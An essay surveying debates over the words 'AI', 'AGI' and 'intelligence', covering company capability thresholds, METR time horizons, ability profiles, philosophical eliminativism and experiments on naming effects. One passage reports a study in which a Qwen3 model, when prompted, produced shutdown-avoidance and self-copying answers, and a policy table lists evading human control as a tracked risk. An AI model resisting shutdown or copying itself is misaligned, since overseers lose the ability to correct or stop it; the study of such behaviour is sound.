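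In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and proposed "powerful AI" instead. Much of his definition lists things such a system could do, such as prove unsolved theorems, use a computer as a remote worker does, and work by itself on tasks that take people weeks. But the definition still uses the word "intelligence", because it also requires the system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields "in terms of pure intelligence".

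OpenAI still says that it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, but it now also sets itself narrower targets. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders can argue about whether OpenAI has met this definition in a way that they cannot with AGI, though the definition does not specify how often the system has to succeed.

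### AGI as a research goal

Altman and Amodei object to the word but keep the goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues object to both in their 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. One laboratory may want software that does most paid work and another may want a machine that learns as children do, yet both say they are pursuing AGI. Because the goal is vague, researchers can't say what result would count as failure, which encourages bad science. The vagueness also hides a choice about whom the technology should serve, because people treat AGI as a technical target when it is partly a political one. They also describe "generality debt", in which developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will eventually do everything.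 They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more people outside the field help choose them.

Bender draws on this paper to explain that "general" is itself ambiguous. The word can mean that a system works on data its developers did not use, that engineers can apply one type of algorithm to many types of data, or, more ambitiously, that a machine learns as flexibly as a person. Bender objects that researchers have treated very large or varied test sets as a substitute for this last kind of generality, and have claimed "natural language understanding" based on them.

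The argument is more convincing about clarity than about research strategy. Models trained on text of every kind can translate, summarize and write code, and they have overtaken many programs built for just one of those jobs. A laboratory committed to better translation might never have trained such a model. However, the people who built language models did have a precise technical target, predicting the next word, and they did not need a definition of AGI to pursue it.

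### Capability thresholds

The most consequential lists of capabilities are in the safety policies of three leading AI companies. Each policy names dangerous capabilities and defines capability thresholds, the levels at which the developer promises extra safeguards. The table gives the versions the companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Named capabilities | What crossing a line triggers |
|---|---|---|
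| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | A higher "AI Safety Level", with tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; evading human control | Tighter security, and an internal review of the remaining risk before release |

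The definitions mostly concern what people could do with a model. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices (people with only basic relevant training) meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. A model could be excellent at chess and law without being close to either level.

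Developers cannot test this directly by asking novices to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedures and trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The results are often unclear, and companies have acted anyway. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for weapons, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI did much the same for biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. A company can therefore use a capability threshold without a precise measurement, as long as its policy includes a rule for what to do when it is unsure.

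The thresholds for AI research are harder to keep narrow. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such an engineer writes code, reads papers, notices odd results and explains them to colleagues, so this capability covers most of a profession.

It is also difficult for outsiders to check. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of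 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Describing a dangerous capability precisely does not oblige anyone to act on it, and a company can change its promises while still using the same names for capabilities. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

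### METR's time horizon

A threshold shows only whether a model has reached it, so researchers need a scale to follow progress over several years. The best-known one uses human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR marks every attempt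 as a pass or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that can be rewritten as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

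Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1. On a four-hour task, t ÷ h is 1, so p is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent. On a one-hour task, p is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, so the model's 80 percent horizon is one hour. On a sixteen-hour task, p is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. If β were 0.5, the 50 percent horizon would still be four hours, but the 80 percent horizon would be only fifteen minutes. Two models with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

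The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works, and models usually finish much faster. A model does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

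In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's figures for November 2026. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) gave the result a more generous headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

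The individual estimates are rough. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Better performance can also lower the estimate. In its March note, METR reported that if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than fifteen minutes, its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from twelve hours to nine, because the best-fitting curve would have been steeper without those few failures.

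The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

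The meaning of a doubling is less certain. Altman had said that the date on which someone declares AGI matters less than the "shockingly smooth exponential" (quoted in AI Magazine, 2025). But whether a curve is smooth depends on the units of its vertical axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has the equal units that a thermometer has. If so, researchers can tell which of two models is better at something but not how much better, and they have no neutral way to tell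 whether progress is speeding up. Time does at least have a meaning outside the test, since an employer may care about the difference between an hour's work and a day's work even if the steps between them are unequal for a machine.

A horizon also applies only to a type of work. METR's January note reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A careful statement therefore has to include the kind of task, the success rate and the people who set the human times. Shortening it to "AI can do 27 hours of work" omits all three and makes the claim general again.

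### Scales for many abilities

METR ranks tasks only by how long they take people. In 2025, Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed rating them on eighteen scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Eleven cover broad abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual a task is and how large it is.

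Each scale starts at 0, for a task that makes no demand of that kind, and rises to 5 or more. Its guide describes every level and gives examples. A question about the timing of tides, for instance, might need level 3 knowledge of natural science, level 2 quantitative reasoning and no understanding of other people. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the guides to about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

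They then gave the questions to fifteen language models. For each model and scale, they plotted how the success rate fell as the demand rose, and defined the model's ability as the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. A time horizon works the same way, but uses human minutes instead of a level of demand. A model's abilities across the scales form its profile. Because tasks are rated on the same scales, anyone can compare what a model can do with what a new task requires.

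Researchers can use the ratings to check what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also tested specialized knowledge and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A low score could therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it didn't know the facts.

The researchers also trained a simple statistical program to predict, from the eighteen demand levels alone, whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It was right about 88 percent of the time for GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Always predicting success would also be right most of the time for a strong model, so the better evidence is that the program beat predictors that worked from the text of the questions. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. What the program learns about a label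 such as "level 4 logical reasoning" on one set of questions evidently helps it predict results on another.

The method still starts with someone's list of abilities, as the psychologists' alternatives to "intelligence" do. It also relies on a language model, GPT-4o, to judge how much reasoning a question needs. If GPT-4o consistently misjudged some kind of question, the profiles would be wrong too, although bad ratings should also have led to bad predictions. All the questions had answers that a computer could mark.

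### Whether "reasoning" is any clearer

Replacing "intelligence" with the claim that a model can reason and plan may achieve very little. "Reasoning" can mean getting answers that people can reach only by reasoning, or the process of moving from premises to a conclusion. A test score is evidence about the answers. Bender suggests that language models only repeat a calculation of likely next words, and that their testers misread the output as reasoning.

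"Planning" has the same two meanings, and experiments can show where they come apart. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati gave language models puzzles about moving stacked blocks into a required order. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of them. The researchers then replaced the names of the moves with unrelated words and left the logic unchanged, and the model solved 52.8 percent. People who disagreed about whether o1-preview could plan could both accept these numbers. The numbers are also more informative than either verdict, since they show that the model depended partly on familiar wording. (Far more capable models have replaced it since.)

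Bender's more basic objection applies to "capability" itself. She points out that claims about capabilities extrapolate from performance on finite benchmarks, and she thinks they are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces the right outputs.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) takes the usual approach. It avoids "intelligence" because the word has no agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology. Instead it uses "capability" for what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", so anyone who doubts a claim about capability can repeat the test. The paper treats alarming terms the same way. In its experiments, "shutdown avoidance" is a label that another AI model attached to certain answers, and does not imply that the tested model wants to survive.

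The experiments show why a summary like "Qwen3 resists shutdown" is inadequate without the test conditions. Hoscilowicz gave models 76 written scenarios designed to elicit behavior such as evading shutdown or copying themselves. With a short added instruction that encouraged such behavior, one version of the Chinese model Qwen3 showed it in 82 percent of its answers. With an instruction that forbade it, the figure was 3 percent.

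This reply works only for claims about performance on the test itself. Hoscilowicz calls capability "clearly observable", but only the outputs and the scores are observable. People buy programs for tasks other than benchmarks, so anyone who wants to use a capability claim has to extrapolate from it, as Bender says.

But people can check an extrapolation by trying new tasks, and they don't always need a theory first. Doctors relied on general anesthetics for more than a century while scientists argued about how the drugs worked. Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks, and most held. Other extrapolations have failed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects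 of its employees. That result supports Bender's warning about benchmarks, but it came from a further test of capabilities.

A theory would help most with rare failures. In a January note, METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99 percent reliability would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, because a smaller set could easily miss the one kind of task the model fails at. For work where one failure in a hundred is too many, a finite benchmark is weak evidence, so Bender's demand to know how the system gets its answers is reasonable.

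OpenAI's announcement of its "research intern" made a capability claim without stating all of its conditions. In September 2026, the company said the intern could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. In November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the process of running a trained model. Both statements can be true, because "can" does not specify a success rate and "well-defined" may exclude much of what researchers do. A manager deciding which tasks to give the agents therefore needs the percentages.

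### Capabilities that are hard to check

The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the cost of timing people on long tasks. Getting two human times for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require paying specialists for 3,200 hours of work, and some of them would fail. Faisal reports that the human times in METR's new set of tasks are mostly estimates. In May 2026 METR had already warned that measurements above sixteen hours on its older set were unreliable.

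The other reason is that much valuable work has no answer key. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at test design, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But such a grade depends on who gives it, and METR has too few of these tasks to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

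The gap may be large. Faisal describes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam, based on figures that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about their own employees' tasks. Naam put the horizon for real work at 80 percent reliability at about nine minutes for Google and sixteen for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly five and eleven hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure.

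Developers can train models by automatically rewarding correct answers, so models tend to improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Those tasks are also the easiest for evaluators to score, so a list of measured capabilities is likely to overrepresent what AI does well. To correct for this, evaluators have to include abilities such as choosing a good research question, even when the only available measure is the opinion of several experts who may disagree.

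## The case for keeping a general word

A person can welcome every specific measure, including time horizons and capability profiles, and still want to keep the words "AI" and "intelligence". Specific measures help people who already know which system and which task they are asking about. Most people don't yet know either, and they need some way to raise the subject.

### The word people already use

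Simon Willison argued in 2024 that the public already uses the term "AI" and that refusing to use it does not teach anyone what the systems can do.

Suppose a man asks his daughter whether he can trust AI with a question about his heart medicine. He needs to hear that a chatbot's answer can sound just as confident when the dose is wrong, and that he should check with a pharmacist. Telling him first that the program isn't really intelligent may be accurate, but it doesn't help him decide whether to take the tablet.

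This argument is stronger against people who correct other people's vocabulary than against Tucker's guidelines, which ask writers to explain how a technology works. A writer who followed them could tell the father everything he needs to know without saying "AI". But readers' questions usually contain "AI", and a writer who prefers another name, such as SALAMI, must first explain what it refers to. Willison's argument also assumes that the word does little harm by itself. Hearing "AI" might make the father trust the program more, which would leave his daughter with more to explain, and only experiments can show whether the word has that effect.

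Appleton takes the opposite view in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI*. Appleton says specialists rarely use the term "AI" and instead talk about neural networks, reinforcement learning or another specific technique. That claim is too strong, since the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use the term. Appleton also says that other people mean different things by "AI", and plenty of conversations about robots taking jobs do go wrong for that reason.

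Appleton compares "AI" with "cancer", a blanket term for many diseases that need different treatments. But the comparison supports keeping a general word. A doctor has to know the type of tumor before choosing a drug, but a hospital can still have a cancer ward, and a patient who doesn't know the type can ask for a cancer specialist. The comparison's weakness is that all cancers involve cells growing out of control, while it is much harder to name something that all AI systems have in common.

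### The field and its laws

"Artificial intelligence" is also the name of a research field with seventy years of books, courses and conferences. Its methods have changed completely more than once. Researchers spent decades on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules written by people, before systems that learn from data took over. The philosopher David Gunkel, writing for IAI, objects that the substitutes people have proposed describe recent machine learning but do not fit symbolic systems, or hybrids that combine the two approaches. "Applied statistics" is a fair description of a language model and a poor one of a program that proves theorems from axioms. (SALAMI does better than Gunkel allows, because its full name mentions inferences as well as learning.)

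Gunkel wants to bring back "cybernetics" in place of "AI". Norbert Wiener introduced the word in 1948 for the study of communication and control in animals and machines. The standard example in cybernetics is the thermostat, which controls a room's temperature without understanding hot and cold. Researchers in a field with that name would have no reason to speculate about whether their machines think. McCarthy later said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. Gunkel therefore sees the choice of name as political and thinks people could reverse it.

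They could, but the new name would also cover thermostats, so a critic who objects that "AI" groups chess programs with face-matching software would have a stronger objection to the new name. The proposer's substitute is therefore less convincing than his objection to the other substitutes.

Renaming a field makes its history harder to trace, even when the new name is good. A student who wanted to know why researchers gave up on hand-written rules would have to look for the older work under one name and the newer work under another. However, people have not always applied the existing name to the same things. Appleton quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the algorithms that find driving directions, which counted as AI when they were developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Nobody calls them AI now. Russell mentions an old saying in the field that as soon as something works,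 it stops being artificial intelligence. The textbooks still include those algorithms, so the academic use of the name still covers work that people no longer call AI in everyday speech.

A more pressing reason to keep the term is legal. Chalmers points out that disputes about words can matter a great deal when someone has to decide whether a law applies or a party has kept a contract. A company that sells software in the European Union needs to know whether its product is an "AI system" under the AI Act, and its lawyers cannot advise it without using the phrase. When OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made Microsoft's rights depend on AGI, a dispute over whether a model was AGI would have been about a word, with a lot of money at stake. Legislators can avoid the phrase in new laws, as Colorado's did, but lawyers will need it as long as the old laws and contracts are in force.

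### When a science should drop a term

These practical arguments show that the words would be inconvenient to give up, but not that scientists are right to think in terms of intelligence. Philosophers have developed their views on that sort of question mainly by considering other words.

Edouard Machery, in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), argued that psychologists should drop the word "concept". Psychologists usually use "a concept of dogs" to mean a body of knowledge about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default to recognize dogs, reason about them or understand sentences about them. They disagree about whether this knowledge is a prototype (a summary of what dogs typically look like and do), a set of exemplars (memories of particular dogs), or something like a small theory that explains, for example, why puppies grow into dogs and not cats.

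Machery thinks that all three exist and that one person may have all three for dogs, but that they have little in common. Psychologists therefore cannot assume that what they learn about prototypes is true of exemplars. A review of his book, *Doing Without Concepts*, quotes him as finding "no evidence that the notion of concept underwrites non-trivial scientific generalizations". In philosophers' terms, he thinks concepts are not a natural kind, a class whose members share enough properties that scientists can learn about all of them by studying some. Gold is the usual example, since a chemist who measures the melting point of one sample learns it for every sample.

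Machery also had a practical reason for dropping the word "concept", and another review, *Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’*, quotes it at length. If psychologists said that people classify things with prototypes, exemplars and theories, they would see that they have to describe each of these and explain how the mind organizes the processes that use them. As long as they say that people use concepts, they may keep looking for a single account of how people classify things.

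The first review judged that this evidence fell far short of justifying such a drastic step. In *Are concepts a natural kind?*, Löhr argues that there is good reason to reject the definition of concepts that the argument assumes, as stable bodies of information that do not depend on context. Machery had defended that definition in *Précis of Doing without Concepts* with evidence about how consistent people are. When people rate how typical animals or objects are of their category on two occasions, their answers correlate at about 0.8. He adds that anyone who reads "A cheetah can outrun a man" thinks of a healthy adult cheetah, not a newborn, though the sentence doesn't specify either. Both findings suggest that some knowledge comes to mind by default, though a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for context to make a difference. Whether to drop the word "concept" therefore depends partly on which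 definition the critic attacks, and the same is bound to be true of "intelligence", which has many more definitions.

"Intelligence" does better than "AI" by Machery's standard. Psychologists have at least one solid generalization about human intelligence, the positive manifold, which nobody could have deduced from the meaning of the word. Jensen would say that the generalization is about g and that scientists can state it without mentioning intelligence, which is true. But the generalization still means that psychologists who keep the word are not using it for an arbitrary collection of things. "AI" does badly because it is hard to think of anything that is true of route planners, face-matching programs and chatbots but not of ordinary software. Whether the scores of general-purpose systems show a pattern like the human one is a separate question that depends on evidence about those systems.

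### Why so many terms are under attack

Philosophers and scientists have made similar proposals about species, attention, memory, health and many other terms. Some philosophers of science think these cases share a common history. Somebody offers a definition of life, for example, and somebody else finds a counterexample. After enough failures, people stop asking which definition is correct and ask which is useful, and they find that several are useful for different purposes. Defining life as whatever can evolve suits researchers trying to make artificial organisms, because they can watch whether their products evolve. The same definition is much less useful for a probe mission that has a few weeks to look for life on another planet. Once a word has several useful definitions and no best one, it is natural to ask whether each definition should have its own name.

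The philosophers who give this explanation recommend dropping words selectively. The case for dropping a word is stronger the more purposes it serves in a debate and the more a conclusion depends on its exact meaning. The exact meaning of "AI" matters little in the name of a university department, but Jensen Huang's advice to "lean into AI" for a sustainable future depends on it entirely, because the advice treats two kinds of program as one.

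They also have an answer to the suggestion that writers should just define their terms. In 2005 Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics, the standard theory of electric charges and fields before quantum physics, is inconsistent. He said what he meant by a theory, but other philosophers of physics still objected that classical electrodynamics is consistent, largely because they had a slightly different idea of what belongs to it. If professional philosophers cannot keep to a definition in the book they are discussing, newspaper readers probably won't keep to a definition of "intelligence" either. Jensen refused to redefine the word because he made the same assumption about readers. One dispute among philosophers is weak evidence for that assumption, but it does show that a careful definition can fail.

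Herman Cappelen's proposal to abandon "democracy" is more radical. In *The Concept of Democracy* he claims that the word means nothing, so people who argue about whether a country is a democracy are not arguing about anything, even something vague. He also claims that speakers can easily find better expressions and could ask better questions by using them. People who want to keep "AI" can challenge both claims as applied to that term. It is loose, but people agree about many cases, which they could hardly do if it had no meaning. Tucker easily found a more informative description of one state's identity checks, but nobody has found one for the subject as a whole, and the reformers who tried could not agree on what to call learning.

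### How a loose word can organize research

The best-developed defense of keeping a general word despite its many definitions concerns the biological term "species". In 1992 Marc Ereshefsky argued that biologists should drop the term and speak instead of biospecies, whose members interbreed; phylospecies, whose members share a line of descent; and ecospecies, which natural selection holds together in a particular environment. These groups form in different ways, and Ereshefsky found no feature that all of them share and other groups lack.

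Brigandt (2003), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepted that biologists need more than one definition of "species" but argued for keeping the general term. In his view, it names an investigative kind. People notice a pattern, in this case that organisms fall into groups whose members look and behave much alike, and suppose that something not yet known produces it. The word stands for whatever that turns out to be. It also sets the standard each new definition has to meet. Biologists largely rejected one definition, which sorted organisms by overall similarity and ignored evolution, because it did not do what they needed. Without the general idea of species, they could only have said that this definition differed from the others.

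Brigandt would drop a general term like "species" if two related things happened. One is that the term stops working in generalizations across different parts of a science, so that ecologists who say "species" always mean "ecospecies". The other is that research undermines the original reason for having the term, and the newer terms serve largely unrelated purposes. He thinks neither has happened. Interbreeding, descent and selection overlap and reinforce each other, so definitions based on them pick out many of the same groups, and a conservation biologist can often count species without choosing a definition.

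"Intelligence", as psychologists use it, fits this description rather well. They noticed the positive manifold and have been looking for its cause ever since. Spearman's general factor, Thomson's bonds, mutualism and the overlap of executive processes are all attempts to explain the same pattern, which is why psychologists treat them as rivals. An eliminativist can answer that "positive manifold" names the pattern more exactly, and for this purpose it does. But psychologists also study reasoning in animals, infants and patients with brain damage, where they may have no table of correlations to refer to.

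Much journalism uses "AI" in a way that meets Brigandt's first condition for elimination. When a newspaper reports that students are using AI to write essays, "AI" means chatbots, and "chatbots" would be clearer. But a historian who writes about AI since 1956 is not using the word as shorthand for any one kind of system.

Some words remain useful in a science even though their meaning changes from one part of it to another. Brigandt (2010), in *The epistemic goal of a concept*, argues that molecular biologists may legitimately use "gene" for different things in different contexts because of the purpose the concept serves. Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, calls such terms patchworks and includes "hardness" among his examples. Engineers measure the hardness of steel by pressing a point into it and measuring the depth of the dent. Rubber springs back,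 so the same test would show that it is harder than steel, and engineers instead test it with an instrument that measures a different property. Each test is one patch of the concept, and none gives the single correct meaning of "hardness".

Haueis thinks a patchwork term is legitimate if the technique in each patch gives reliable results, if the things it is applied to are similar enough, and if the property it picks out helps scientists describe, classify or explain how those things behave. By these standards, IQ tests are a respectable patch for people from the population on which the test was standardized. The scores are repeatable, the people are broadly alike, and the scores predict how children do at school, even if psychologists disagree about what they explain.

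The same test may not work on a machine. A language model may have read thousands of similar questions, so its IQ score could look familiar without meaning what it would mean for a person. Researchers who use "intelligence" for both have to remember which patch of the concept they are using, and the shared word makes that easy to forget. Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, accept that patchworks can fail and examine cases in which scientists themselves decided that a term needed tidying up. In other work, Haueis argues that scientists can revise a concept instead of keeping it as it is or abandoning it.

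One argument for keeping a general word, even if each of its specific uses could have its own name, is that it helps researchers develop new uses. Psychologists measure attention in adults by reaction times, in infants by where they look, and in brain scans by activity in the visual cortex. In each case, researchers give someone several things to select from and find a way to tell which one they selected. Researchers who want to study intelligence in a new kind of subject also have a rough plan. They set problems that the subject has not met before and cannot solve by memory alone. The plan is useful, but a researcher could write it down without the word "intelligence", so it supports keeping the general idea more than keeping the particular word.

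Ereshefsky later decided against eliminating "species". Students learn the word early, and it appears throughout field guides and in laws. He saw no pressing need to remove it as long as biologists were careful. People give nearly the same reasons for keeping "AI".

### Taking the word away to see what is left

When people argue about intelligence, it is often unclear whether they disagree about anything besides what the word means. Chalmers illustrates this with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who accept both statements no longer disagree about whether he goes round the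 squirrel.

Chalmers's test is useful when nobody can supply neat definitions. Two people stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything. If they don't, the dispute was probably only about the word. A sentence they still disagree about counts only if it is part of the original dispute, meaning that if they came to agree on whether it was true or false, they would also agree about the original question. Chalmers excludes sentences that would settle the question only by settling how to use the word. For example, two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but settling that would only help them decide what to call a planet.

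Now apply the test to the question "Is this model intelligent?"

Ana and Raj have read a model's results on three hundred tests. They agree on every score, on how the model works and on how well it would do on any other task. Ana calls it intelligent because it solves problems that people need intelligence to solve. Raj says it is not, because it has no body and did not learn the way a child does. If they can't use "intelligent", "smart" or "clever", Ana says that the model solves the problems, Raj says that it has no body and learned from text, and each agrees with the other. They may still feel that they disagree, but the only disagreement they can identify is about how people ought to use a word.

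Mei and Tom accept the same three hundred scores. Mei calls the model intelligent because she expects it to do nearly as well on tasks unlike any it has seen. Tom does not, because he thinks it succeeded on the tests by drawing on similar material in its training data. If they stop using the word "intelligent", they still disagree about whether the model would complete at least thirty of fifty new tasks of a different kind, written by people who have never seen the tests. They can find out by having the tasks written and giving them to the model. The block puzzles with disguised names, on which o1-preview did much worse, tested a similar expectation.

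Suppose the model completes forty of the tasks. If Tom changes his mind and calls it intelligent, the sentence was part of the original dispute. If he admits he was wrong about the tasks but still won't call it intelligent, the dispute was partly about the word. They may also disagree about whether the new tasks were "of a different kind". If so, they can bar that phrase too and say exactly how the tasks must differ, since Chalmers allows people to repeat the procedure as needed.

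As a shortcut in disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's meaning a number. Intelligence₁ might be success on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and intelligence₂ might be the ability to learn from a few examples, as children do. People can then ask what each is good for. An employer choosing software may care mainly about intelligence₁, while a scientist studying how children learn will care more about intelligence₂. Chalmers thinks that once people agree on what each is good for, it matters very little which is "really" intelligence.

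The test supports both sides of the argument over vocabulary. As eliminativists would predict, Mei and Tom could state their real disagreement more clearly without the word "intelligence". But they found that disagreement by starting from a quarrel about intelligence and asking each other what they meant. They avoided the word only during the argument and could use it again afterwards. Someone can accept everything Chalmers says about the method and still call the subject AI.

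The accusation that a dispute is "just semantics" is also easy to misuse, because a person who is losing an argument can always make it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* notes that it carries a heavy burden of proof when made against philosophers, who generally choose their words carefully. People chatting about AI are less careful, so the accusation will more often be right, but whoever makes it should still have to apply the test.

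Chalmers mentions that people can also agree in words only. Two managers may both call a new model intelligent and decide to buy it. One means that it did well on exam questions, and the other means that it will handle customers' unusual requests. Because they have no dispute, neither thinks to bar the word, and they discover the difference only after they have paid.

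## Whether the name changes what people believe

Much of the case for renaming AI rests on the factual claim that the word "intelligence" makes people overrate machines or defer to them. Tucker relies on this claim to explain the Georgetown decision, and Willison's advice to keep saying "AI" assumes it is mostly wrong. Researchers have tested it by describing the same system in different words to different people and comparing their answers.

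The FrameWorks research that Tucker cited did not compare people who had heard the name "AI" with people who had heard another name, so it did not test whether the name changes what people believe. The people who likened prediction to divination were discussing predictive algorithms, so the narrower subject had evidently not made the software less mysterious to them.

### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments that varied only the name given to a system. In the first, 397 adults, most of them British, each saw one of ten names and learned nothing else about the system. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about it, for instance that it has intentions or great capabilities. The table gives the average ratings for six of the names.

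| Name | Human-like | Capable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 3.52 |
| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.45 | 3.37 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.43 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.91 |

"Artificial intelligence" sounded the most human-like of the ten names. But its rating was below the midpoint of 3, so on average people leaned towards denying that AI had beliefs, desires or free will.

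The name also affected how capable the system seemed. "Artificial intelligence" scored more than half a point above "decision support system", a gap larger than the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). The name accounted for 18 percent of the variation in ratings of capability and 14 percent of the variation in human-likeness. But people rated a "computer program" at least as capable as "artificial intelligence", so a reformer who wants to lower expectations would do better with "automated system" than with "computer program".

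The same people then rated whether the system would be better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and evaluating job interviews. The name made no significant difference. The average rating under every name was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence". The task made a larger difference, with the average for diagnosing mental illness 1.73 points below the average for identifying faces. People who hear "AI" may picture something grander but still judge each task separately. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human hid part of the name's effect, because people may have thought of every system simply as "not a human".

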